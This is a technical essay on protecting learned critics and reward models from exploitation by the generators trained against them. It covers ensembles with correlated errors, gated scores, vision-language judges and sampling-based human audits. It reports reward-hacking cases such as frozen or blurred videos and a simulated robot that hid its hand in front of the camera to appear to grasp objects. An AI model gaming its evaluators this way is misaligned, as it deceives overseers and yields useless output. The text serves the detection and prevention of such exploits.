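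The scores also need a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that a preference-trained critic learns only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. A critic that added ten points to every score for that prompt would fit the training data equally well, but the ensemble's minimum score would then almost never come from that critic. They solved this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

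### Shared errors set the limit

Critics that learn from similar data rarely make independent mistakes. Let each critic's error have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the errors of any two critics have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean error combines $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

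Each critic's error behaves like the sum of a part that all the critics share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks only the separate parts. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, averaging five critics reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.82, and no number of critics can reduce it below 0.77. Two critics with independent errors would reduce it to 0.71.

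This limits what selection can achieve. When quality and error varied equally, the highest-scoring of 1,000 levels had an expected quality of 2.29. Averaging five critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 raises this to 2.50, and adding more such critics can't raise it above 2.56. Five critics with independent errors would raise it to 2.96.

Approval decisions have the same weakness. If three critics each approve 5% of bad levels and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only 0.0125% of bad levels (0.05³). But if 1% of bad levels fall in a blind spot that all three share, and their mistakes on the rest remain independent, they will jointly approve about 1%, or 80 times as many. Each critic still approves 5% of bad levels overall, so testing each one separately gives the same results as before. A generator that trains on their joint approval can learn to produce the levels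 in the blind spot, all of which will pass.

Developers therefore need to test all the critics on the same levels and count how often they approve the same bad one. This count can be too low because it comes from levels made before the generator trained against the ensemble. Critics that differ only in their starting weights may be too similar, as the fooled image classifiers were.

### Ensembles of language reward models

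The controlled experiments on learned ensembles used language models rather than world content, and the models were small by current standards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of chatbot answers, then trained five smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

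Coste and colleagues first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. As selection became stricter, the large model's score never fell with the minimum or with the mean minus a multiple of the variance, but it did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

The decline in true quality was harder to prevent when training a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the chatbot's final score. Adding a fourth ensemble member made a clear difference, but a fifth added little.

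Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the chatbot trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the rule penalised variance. The penalty evidently kept the chatbot away from answers that only some members overrated. But low disagreement doesn't prove the answers are good, because the members may all make the same mistake. The experiment could not fully test for such mistakes, since any quirk of the large reward model counted as true quality.

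Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and looked directly for errors that ensemble members share. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

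These reward models performed about equally well on ordinary tests. For example, the middle-sized models judged summaries with an average accuracy of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining picked the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate each other's choices, and this persisted in the larger models.

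Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked less well than the other rules they tried, the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

Even the more diverse ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. Models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Ensemble members with different pretraining seeds still shared the same preference data, so they could all learn the same errors from it.

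This kind of diversity also requires pretraining several models. Even fine-tuned copies need extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Evaluators of world content can differ in ways that need fewer resources. One evaluator can receive rendered images and another the level's layout, or one can learn from playtests and another from human ratings.

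### Critics that check different qualities

In the platform game, the critic counted enemies and ignored gaps. Three such critics would offset one another's miscounts but would all approve a ten-tile gap. A program that measures gaps would stop this exploit, but the three enemy counters could not reveal a bug in that program. Using several critics for the same quality protects against individual errors. Adding critics for other qualities stops the generator from raising one score by sacrificing something another critic measures. A developer who wants both kinds of protection needs several dissimilar critics for each quality.

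*WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two rewards to train the steerable world model that later served as the comparison for WorldReward. For the first, a 3D model estimated the camera's path, and a program checked whether it matched the user's commands. The second was the average HPSv3 score for the look of individual frames.

For each situation, the world model generated 16 versions of the next short clip. The researchers standardised each reward within the group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then combined the results:

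$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,a_{\text{commands}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,a_{\text{appearance}}$$

Training moved the model towards clips with a high combined score and away from those with a low one. The researchers also tried each reward alone, with these results on long videos with combined movements:

| Training reward | Commands followed | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.7% | −0.33 |
| Commands only | 36.4% | −2.67 |
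| Appearance only | 11.5% | 1.01 |
| Both | 54.8% | 0.73 |

When trained on either reward alone, the model found an exploit that the other reward would have penalised. With only the appearance reward, it produced attractive clips with little or no motion, and with only the command reward, visual quality collapsed. The model also followed commands much better with both rewards than with the command reward alone, probably because the visual collapse made training unstable.

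The table cannot show whether anything else got worse, because Wang and colleagues evaluated the model with the same two rewards they used to train it. They acknowledge that they had no reliable measure of whether picture quality drifts over a long video or whether a place still looks the same when the camera returns to it. Large-scale training did degrade quality over long videos, which neither reward measured or could prevent, so they used fewer updates and a lower learning rate.

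### Measures that reward frozen video

HPSv3 scores single frames, so it doesn't reward motion in a clip. Measures of steadiness have a similar weakness, as the still scenes in the CORE experiments showed. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many automated measures with human ratings of robot world models. People rated each predicted episode from 0 to 3, mainly on whether the task's success or failure matched the result with the real robot. The episodes came from a public competition with more than 100 teams.

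Across the submissions, human ratings correlated negatively with measures of background consistency (−0.45) and pixel stability (−0.42). Ma and colleagues explain that a completely frozen video is very steady but useless for predicting what the robot will do, because it ignores every action.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because they also describe both measures as penalizing too little motion. Either the penalty was too weak or something else contributed. Steadiness isn't always a bad sign, since a measure of whether objects keep their appearance had the highest correlation with the human ratings of any measure, at 0.88.

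An ensemble can make this problem worse if several members reward the same thing. Suppose freezing a video raises three steadiness scores by 10 points each and lowers one motion score by 25. The average of the four still rises by 1.25 points. A developer who adds a fourth steadiness measure to make the ensemble more reliable would increase the reward for freezing.

### When a good score can't offset a failure

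Any weighted average lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. With WorldCompass's weights, a clip that scores two standard deviations above its group's average on visual quality can score one standard deviation below average on following commands and still get an average combined score. That may be reasonable when comparing two acceptable clips, but a sharp image doesn't make a clip acceptable if the robot never picks up the cup.

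Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, examined robot videos generated during training against two existing reward models and found four recurring exploits. In some videos, blur, shadows or obstructions hid the defects; one video with an obstruction still scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. In others, the robot hardly moved, or the background became simpler, which left less to get wrong. Still others appeared to satisfy the prompt while breaking physical laws.

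Their alternative uses a vision-language model as an agent that gathers evidence before it scores a video. The agent first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so that it is less likely to report an action merely because the instruction mentions it. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the description with the list, rechecks disputed frames, and uses two tools, one that tracks points across the video and one that measures how much the motion differs from a learned model's predictions. The agent uses the tools' results as evidence, but they don't add directly to the score.

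The agent's findings become three numbers, for task completion ($T$), physical plausibility ($P$) and visual quality ($V$), which give the score

$$R = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P)$$

Good visuals could still offset task failure. A clear, plausible video of a robot that achieves nothing has $T = 0$ and $P = V = 1$, so it scores 0.30. A video with partial progress, major physical defects and severely degraded images has $T = 0.45$, $P = 0.25$ and $V = 0.3$, so it scores 0.25. The researchers therefore added a gate that sets the score to zero if the task clearly failed or if the video doesn't show enough to justify credit. If a required tool fails, the video gets no score at all and is excluded from training.

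Li and colleagues tested the gate on 60 videos that deserved no credit and 20 that showed real progress, using two different vision-language models as the agent:

| Agent's model | Bad videos given credit, without gate | With gate | Good videos scored zero, without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 48 of 60 | 0 | 3 of 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 of 60 | 3 | 1 of 20 | 1 |

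Much of this improvement follows from the formula, because an ungated failure usually scores a little above zero. Recognising the failures is harder, and the agent did that well while wrongly flagging very few of the good videos. But the labels came from an automatic process, and the researchers had used these same videos while developing the system. They acknowledge that the results don't show how well it would work on new ones.

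The evidence from training is weaker. Three world models improved by 0.8 to 3.1 points on questions about what their videos showed, when scored by a model that did not supply the reward. But Li and colleagues also introduced a new way of varying the videos during training. With the same reward and an existing method of variation, one world model scored 84.03, barely above its original 83.87, though the two scores may come from different image resolutions. They report no training run without the gate, so its effect on exploitation during training is unknown.

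### Judges with opposite biases

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining vision-language models as judges did not cancel their biases, though it gives no figures for the combinations. It compared the models' verdicts with human verdicts on whether robots completed their tasks in 468 videos. Qwen3-VL tended to accept failures as successes, while the older Qwen2.5-VL tended to reject successes. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time.

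For example, suppose a lenient judge approves 90% of successful videos and 60% of failed ones, while a strict judge approves 40% and 10%. If half the videos are successful, the lenient judge approves 75% of all videos and the strict judge 25%. Their average approval rate is 50%, which matches the true success rate.

The verdicts on individual videos are much less useful. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the lenient judge approves a video that the strict judge rejects for 54% of successful videos and 54% of failed ones. The two verdicts together therefore give no information about success for more than half the videos. Requiring both judges to approve would pass only 36% of successful videos and 6% of failed ones, which isn't much different from using the strict judge alone.

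Training one judge better may help more than adding another. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on human ratings of robot videos, with most of the weight on getting the final score right. On more than 5,000 videos, the model's score exactly matched the human rating 87.8% of the time. Khose and colleagues used different videos and a different rating scale, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

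Khose and colleagues instead added checks for specific defects. An object detector compared each generated video with real footage and recorded objects that appeared, vanished, drifted or jumped. In one set of robot videos, the world model Cosmos Predict2 produced fewer objects absent from the real footage than its successor, Predict2.5. Predict2 was also more useful for robot control. Controllers built on it succeeded in 95.5% of simulated tasks, compared with 86.7% for Predict2.5. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and all the defect checks rely on the same detector, so its errors can affect all of them.

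### A critic that reads the floor plan

A rule-based evaluator can give an ensemble a member whose errors come from a different source. *SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) evaluates furnished rooms by reading each object's position, size and orientation from the layout instead of judging rendered images. Its rules come from three collections of indoor scenes and photographs and cover, for example, the normal size of a desk, which objects tend to appear together and how often a sofa stands with its back to a wall. SceneCritic checks a new room against these patterns, tests whether objects overlap and lists each violation.

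SceneCritic compares its evaluator with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored rendered views. Gemini gave one room 75% from one viewpoint and 55% from another. Even when it scored the same images twice, its rating of one generator's rooms for sensible content shifted by about nine points. SceneCritic avoids these errors because it scores the layout, which is the same from every viewpoint.

Sixteen people then compared rooms from different generators. SceneCritic matched their preferences in 94% of comparisons for easy rooms and 83% for complex ones, while Gemini matched them in 59% and 47%. SceneCritic's percentages equal 17/18 and 15/18 when rounded, so they may come from very few comparisons, even though the participants made 594 judgements in total.

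A visual critic can still suggest useful improvements. When Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its own layouts, SceneCritic's orientation score reached 43.7 with feedback from simple geometric rules, 50.7 with feedback on the layout as text and 55.8 with feedback on rendered images. A developer could therefore let a visual model propose changes and use SceneCritic to decide whether to keep them.

SceneCritic's rules come from existing rooms, so it can penalise a sensible but unusual arrangement, and a generator trained on its score might produce only the most typical rooms. It also accepts an object's label without checking its shape, so a badly deformed chair passes if its size and position are right. Sengupta and colleagues did not train a generator against SceneCritic, so nobody knows how easily one could exploit these weaknesses.

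A visual critic would probably catch the deformed chair, and SceneCritic could catch two cabinets whose overlap is hidden by the camera angle. Requiring both to approve a room would stop many failures that one of them alone would miss. But both would approve a cabinet with a jammed door, because neither a layout nor a still image shows whether the door moves. Finding that fault requires a physics test that tries to open the door.

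## Periodic human audits

In a human audit, people review a sample of the approved content at intervals while the generator keeps training. Automated tests, such as a physics test for jammed doors, find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. People who walk through a generated room can notice other faults, but they can't visit every room.

### How an audit works

Before the first audit, the developers turn the intended criterion into written questions. "Is this a good level?" depends on taste, whereas "Can the player get from the start to the exit?" has a definite answer. They should also decide how many failures will make them stop the generator, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. Each audit then has five steps:

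1. Draw a random sample from everything the critic has approved since the last audit.
2. Remove the critic's scores.
3. Have reviewers judge each item by the written questions.
4. Compare their verdicts with the critic's.
5. Recall bad content, relabel it, retrain the critic or stop the generator, depending on what the comparison shows.

The sample has to be random because a hand-picked one will probably contain the levels the developers like best. Hiding the scores matters because a reviewer who knows the critic gave a level 9.8 out of 10 may look at it less carefully. Reviewers would still know that every level had passed, so it helps to mix in some that the critic rejected. Reviewing these also shows how many good levels the critic rejects.

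Three bad levels in a sample of 300 suggest that about 1% of all approved levels are bad (95% confidence interval: about 0.2% to 2.9%), or 1,000 out of 100,000. Deleting only those three would leave almost all the bad levels in the collection. The developers need to find out what the bad levels have in common, such as a gap wider than five tiles, and search the whole collection for it. They can then recall every match, label the matches "reject" and retrain the critic on them. If the flaw is becoming more common, they should stop the generator first, because otherwise it will keep training on scores they know to be wrong. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* automates a similar cycle, with simulations instead of reviewers.

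### How many items to review

If a share $p$ of the approved content is bad, and reviewers recognise every bad item they see, the chance that a random sample of $n$ items contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of items are defective, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no defects. An audit that finds no defects in 300 items therefore rules out a defect rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of $n$ items, the limit is roughly $3/n$. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

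A clean audit of 300 levels still allows for up to 1,000 bad ones among 100,000. It also says little about rare flaws. The table shows the chance that an audit completely misses a defect family, meaning a group of bad items with the same flaw:

| Share of output with the flaw | 30 items reviewed | 300 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
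| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

Human reviewers miss some flaws. If they notice a flaw only half the time, it is as hard to find as one that is half as common, so finding none in a sample of 300 levels rules out only rates above 2%. Developers can measure how often reviewers miss flaws by adding levels they know to be bad to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

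Critic exploitation often makes bad content easier to find, because the generator can repeat one successful exploit in much of its output. If half of all rooms have a doorway too narrow for the robot, a random sample of ten rooms has about a 99.9% chance of including at least one with the flaw. Reviewers who see the rooms side by side may also notice the repetition.

Many small exploits are harder to fix than one large one. If 5% of a generator's approved levels are bad, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 bad levels, enough to show that there is a problem. This is true whether the bad levels all share one flaw or the generator has 50 different flaws, each in 0.1% of its approved levels. But with 50 flaws, the 15 bad levels will reveal only about 13 of them on average, and developers who retrain the critic on those will leave the other 37 or so in place.

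### Extra checks on high scores and unusual designs

A random sample wastes effort if the developers have some idea where the critic's mistakes are. In an earlier example, a generator produced an item overrated by a million points once in 100,000 outputs. A random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of containing such an item, but the ten highest-scoring items in a batch of a million would mostly be items of this kind.

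The same approach helps in less extreme cases. Suppose a flaw affects 10% of the levels in the top 1% by score and no others, or 0.1% of all levels. A random sample of 300 levels has a 74% chance of missing it. If the developers instead sample 100 levels from the top 1% and 200 from the rest, that chance falls below one in 10,000. But the 200 levels are a weaker check on the lower-scoring levels. If the same number of flawed levels were spread evenly among those instead, the developers would miss the flaw about 82% of the time.

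The developers also have to weight the results. Ten bad levels among the 100 top scorers and none among the other 200 would make 3.3% of the sample, but the top scorers are only 1% of the approved content. The estimated defect rate is therefore

$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0\% = 0.1\%$$

Reviewers should also give unusual levels extra checks, because a critic is most likely to be badly wrong about content unlike its training examples. In the platform game, a reviewer could start with levels whose gaps are wider than any in the training data. This works only for features somebody has thought to measure, so a more general measure of each level's distance from its nearest training example also helps.

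Auditors can also choose items on which the members of an ensemble disagree, although this cannot reveal a mistake that all the members share. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement to decide which clips of an agent's behaviour people should compare, but they called the method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Targeted checks should therefore supplement rather than replace the random sample.

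### How often to audit

If the critic approves $r$ levels a day, a share $p$ of them have a flaw, and audits are $T$ days apart, then up to

$$r \times p \times T$$

bad levels can get through before the next audit. At 10,000 levels a day, a flaw in 10% of them lets through up to 7,000 bad levels between weekly audits, or 1,000 between daily ones.

This limit holds only if the next audit finds the flaw. A flaw in 0.1% of levels produces just 70 bad levels a week, but a weekly sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. Finding the flaw takes about four audits on average, and there is a 5% chance that ten audits all miss it.

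For the same effort, small, frequent audits are better than large, infrequent ones. Ten weekly samples of 300 have the same 95% chance of catching that rare flaw as a single sample of 3,000 at the end. But weekly audits would catch a flaw that affects 10% of levels within a week, whereas the single audit could let 70,000 bad levels through before catching it.

Developers can also hold back new levels until they pass an audit, so that a longer interval between audits makes players wait longer instead of giving them more bad content. This doesn't protect the generator, which keeps training against the critic in the meantime, so it makes sense to schedule audits by the number of training updates as well as by date. In the CORE experiments, generated videos started to blur after about 15 generator updates against a frozen critic, so a weekly audit could easily have come too late.

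### What people notice that scores miss

Audits are worth the effort only if human judgement adds something to the computed scores. Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, tested this with 37 volunteers. Each played one level from each of four generators for a *Super Mario Bros.* clone, then rated its enjoyment, appearance and difficulty on a seven-point scale. For the same 148 levels, the researchers calculated four common metrics:

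- Leniency adds points for power-ups and subtracts points for enemies, gaps and other hazards.
- Linearity measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line.
- Density counts how many hills overlap.
- Compression distance measures how much the structures of two levels differ.

Two of the generators used a technique from Reis, Lelis and Gal's *Human Computation for Procedural Content Generation in Platform Games*, in which people rate small pieces of levels and a program combines the pieces into full levels. One generator arranged the pieces so that difficulty rose to a peak and then fell, and the other varied the difficulty at random. The two generators' scores differed by no more than 0.03 on any of the four metrics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Players nevertheless enjoyed the levels with the planned rise and fall more, rating them 2.24 on average, against 2.70 for the random ones, where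 1 was the best.

The four generators' average scores on the leniency metric ranged from 0.45 to 0.77, but players' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between generators. Across all levels, leniency correlated with rated difficulty at only 0.199, and none of the metrics correlated with enjoyment.

These were simple formulas that nobody had designed to measure enjoyment, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained critic would do as badly. Mariño and colleagues also point out that metrics are better for some purposes, such as judging how varied a generator's levels are, because each volunteer would have to play many levels to judge that.

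Better metrics can come close to human agreement. *Understanding Mario* (Summerville, Mariño and colleagues, 2017) tested 89 metrics against 2,715 ratings of 1,437 short levels. The best predictor of difficulty was the number of enemies, which had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. When two people rated the same levels, their ratings had a correlation of 0.80.

A developer might therefore use enemy count as a critic of difficulty, but all the levels came from one generator, which Summerville and colleagues warn may make levels harder mainly by adding enemies. The platform-game critic that counted enemies and ignored gaps has the same weakness. A new generator could get a high difficulty score from such a critic by placing a long row of enemies that never get in the player's way, and people who played those levels would soon notice.

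In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) tested whether people prefer the results of a search that optimises a fixed critic, using pictures instead of world content. They evolved abstract images for 25 generations, with a model trained on people's ratings of photographs as the critic. The model's score rose, but 31 people who compared the best results with random images from the same generator preferred the evolved ones only 49% of the time. When the average rating of five people guided the search, the figure was 60%. The final test used only ten images from each search, but it showed that the rising score had not made the images noticeably more attractive.

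*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human ratings of generated worlds considered here. Ten annotators rated driving videos from 1 to 10 on realism, physical plausibility, consistency in space and time, and how safely the traffic behaved. They worked in two independent groups and re-examined a video when the groups' ratings diverged. Alongside each video, they watched three synchronised views that showed object types, estimated depth and a 3D box around each vehicle or pedestrian.

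The result was 26,808 ratings, each with a short written reason. The average model scored between 2 and 3 out of 10. Automated measures had already ranked the models, but a model's videos can be statistically closer to real footage and still be unconvincing. The human ratings show that even the better models were far from convincing, and the written reasons can help developers find out why.

The ratings took about two minutes each and more than 930 hours in total. At that pace, judging one criterion takes almost 11 hours for 300 videos and about 107 hours for 3,000. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a vision-language model on the ratings to judge further videos. *Is Your Driving World Model an All-Around Player?* (Kong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which the car drove along the pavement and through solid objects. The model gave the video 6 out of 10 for realism but,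 because of these errors, no more than 4 on any other criterion, a difference that a single overall score could have hidden.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the ratings could also supply rewards for training world models. A developer who does this needs new ratings for the next audit, because the old ones can't provide an independent check on a critic that learned from them.

### Retraining on new labels

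When an audit finds bad content, developers can use its labels to improve the critic. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from experiments with agents and language models, because nobody seems to have run them with generated worlds.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one with better behaviour. A reward predictor learned from these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. People kept comparing clips throughout training, so the predictor could learn from the agent's new behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

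The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any. An untrained player rarely scores, so the predictor probably learned little about scoring from the early clips. A critic of generated levels would have the same problem if its only labels came from the generator's early output.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated relabelling in more detail, using small language models. As in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a large reward model replaced human judges, and its scores counted as true quality. In each of four rounds, the current chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the large model labelled them. A much smaller reward model was then trained on those labels, and a chatbot was trained to earn high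 scores from the smaller model.

Relabelling helped a lot. In the first round, true quality fell sharply once the chatbot had moved far enough from its original behaviour, and its average score dropped below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the chatbot had moved just as far. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

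Reward models trained on the labels from every round did best. Training on only the newest labels, or on a mixture of old and new labels of the same total size, also worked but less well. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger amount of data, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of remembering old exploits from the benefit of having more labels.

Retraining the critic did not always repair a generator that had already exploited it. Resetting the chatbot to its original version in every round was the most reliable method. When the researchers continued from the latest chatbot, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. This suggests that developers of world content should return to a saved generator from before the exploit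 and train it against the corrected critic.

Wolf and colleagues found that even the retrained reward models became less reliable as the chatbot's answers moved away from those labelled by the large model, which stood in for people. This happened in every round, most strongly in the first, so a successful audit doesn't justify skipping the next one.

### Disagreement and fatigue

Human verdicts have errors of their own. Summerville and colleagues measured how consistently people rate Mario levels. Two volunteers had rated 453 of the same levels, and one of them had rated 38 levels twice:

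| Rating | Correlation between two people | Correlation when one person rates twice |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Enjoyment | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Appearance | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Two people are too few to establish how much players differ, but the results show why audit questions should be specific. If a critic and a reviewer disagree about whether a level is fun, the critic may be no more wrong than another player would be. Disagreement about whether the exit is reachable is much stronger evidence of a critic error, and a person can settle it by playing the level.

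Some ratings are mistakes. In the same data, people gave the highest difficulty score to one level with a single, easily avoided enemy and to another in which it was impossible to die. Others rated these levels very easy, so Summerville and colleagues suspect that the first group misread the scale or didn't take the task seriously.

Reviewer mistakes matter most when real defects are rare. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of good levels, a sample of 300 will produce about six false alarms. With a true defect rate of 1%, only three of roughly nine flagged levels would be bad. A second reviewer can check the flagged levels, but also has to check some of the levels that passed to find bad ones the first reviewer missed.

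Fatigue makes reviewers more likely to miss defects. Hall and Yaman note that people who guide an evolutionary search tend to tire after a few generations. They limited each generation to 15 images, but each person still had to make 375 ratings over 25 generations. An audit may be more tedious, because almost every item is fine and reviewers can get into the habit of approving whatever comes next. Short sessions and planted defects help keep reviewers alert, and a falling detection rate on the planted defects shows when they need a break.

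### A hand in front of the camera

A reviewer who judges by appearances can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Human evaluators preferred clips in which the robot seemed to succeed. Training on those preferences made the behaviour more common, and this didn't require the robot to have any notion of deceiving people.

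More labels from the same camera would have made the problem worse, because each mistaken preference reinforced the trick. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made the hand's position easier to judge. This fixed that problem, but other tasks may have blind spots that the lines would not reveal.

A generator is less likely to learn to exploit reviewers' blind spots when audits only measure quality than when it is trained directly on reviewers' preferences. The risk grows when developers retrain the critic on the audit's verdicts, or keep whichever generator passes the most audits. A room generator could then produce more of the faults that reviewers overlook, such as a bad joint behind a sofa. Reviewers should therefore sometimes change the camera angle or move the furniture, and some of the evidence should come from tests that don't rely on what they see. In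 the robot's case, developers could have lifted the hand in simulation to check whether the object came with it.

### Playing the level and running the world

Reviewers who see only screenshots would miss a jammed door no matter how many rooms they checked. A short play session can also miss faults, such as a quest that breaks only if the player sells a particular item an hour before needing it. Sections approved separately can also fail when joined. If one section of a Mario level ends with a five-tile gap and the next begins with another, the player may be able to clear each gap on its own but not the ten-tile gap they form together.

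Playing levels from start to finish can reveal these faults, and an agent can do some of the playing. Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, had a planning agent play generated levels and used its behaviour to estimate their difficulty and diversity. They measured diversity by comparing the agent's sequences of actions, so two levels with different scenery would count as similar if the agent made the same moves in both. A reviewer who looked only at pictures might miss that similarity.

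Simulated driving can reveal failures that do not show up in scores on generated video. Liang and colleagues tested five world models with driving software trained in advance. In "open-loop" tests, the software planned a route from generated video, but its decisions did not move the car. The models scored between 71% and 79%. In "closed-loop" tests, the software's decisions moved the car, and the world model had to generate what happened next. The software completed only 7% to 14% of each route on average, often because the car crashed or left the road. The open-loop scores gave little indication of these failures, though some may have come from the driving software rather than the generated world.

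Human ratings of realism were also a poor guide to whether the videos were useful. The world model OpenDWM had the highest rating, but an object detector scored 22% on its videos, compared with 33% on those from another model, DiST-4D. A developer who wants synthetic training data would need to run the detector as well as ask people what looks real.

An automated player can't replace human players, because it may not make the mistakes people make. One short level in the Mario data had two piranha plants, which rise out of pipes and then go back in. A patient player can wait for them to retreat, and Summerville and colleagues' statistical model gave the level the lowest difficulty score, but a person rated it 6 out of 7. The researchers suggest that a beginner who didn't know how the plants behave could easily jump over a pipe just as one came up.
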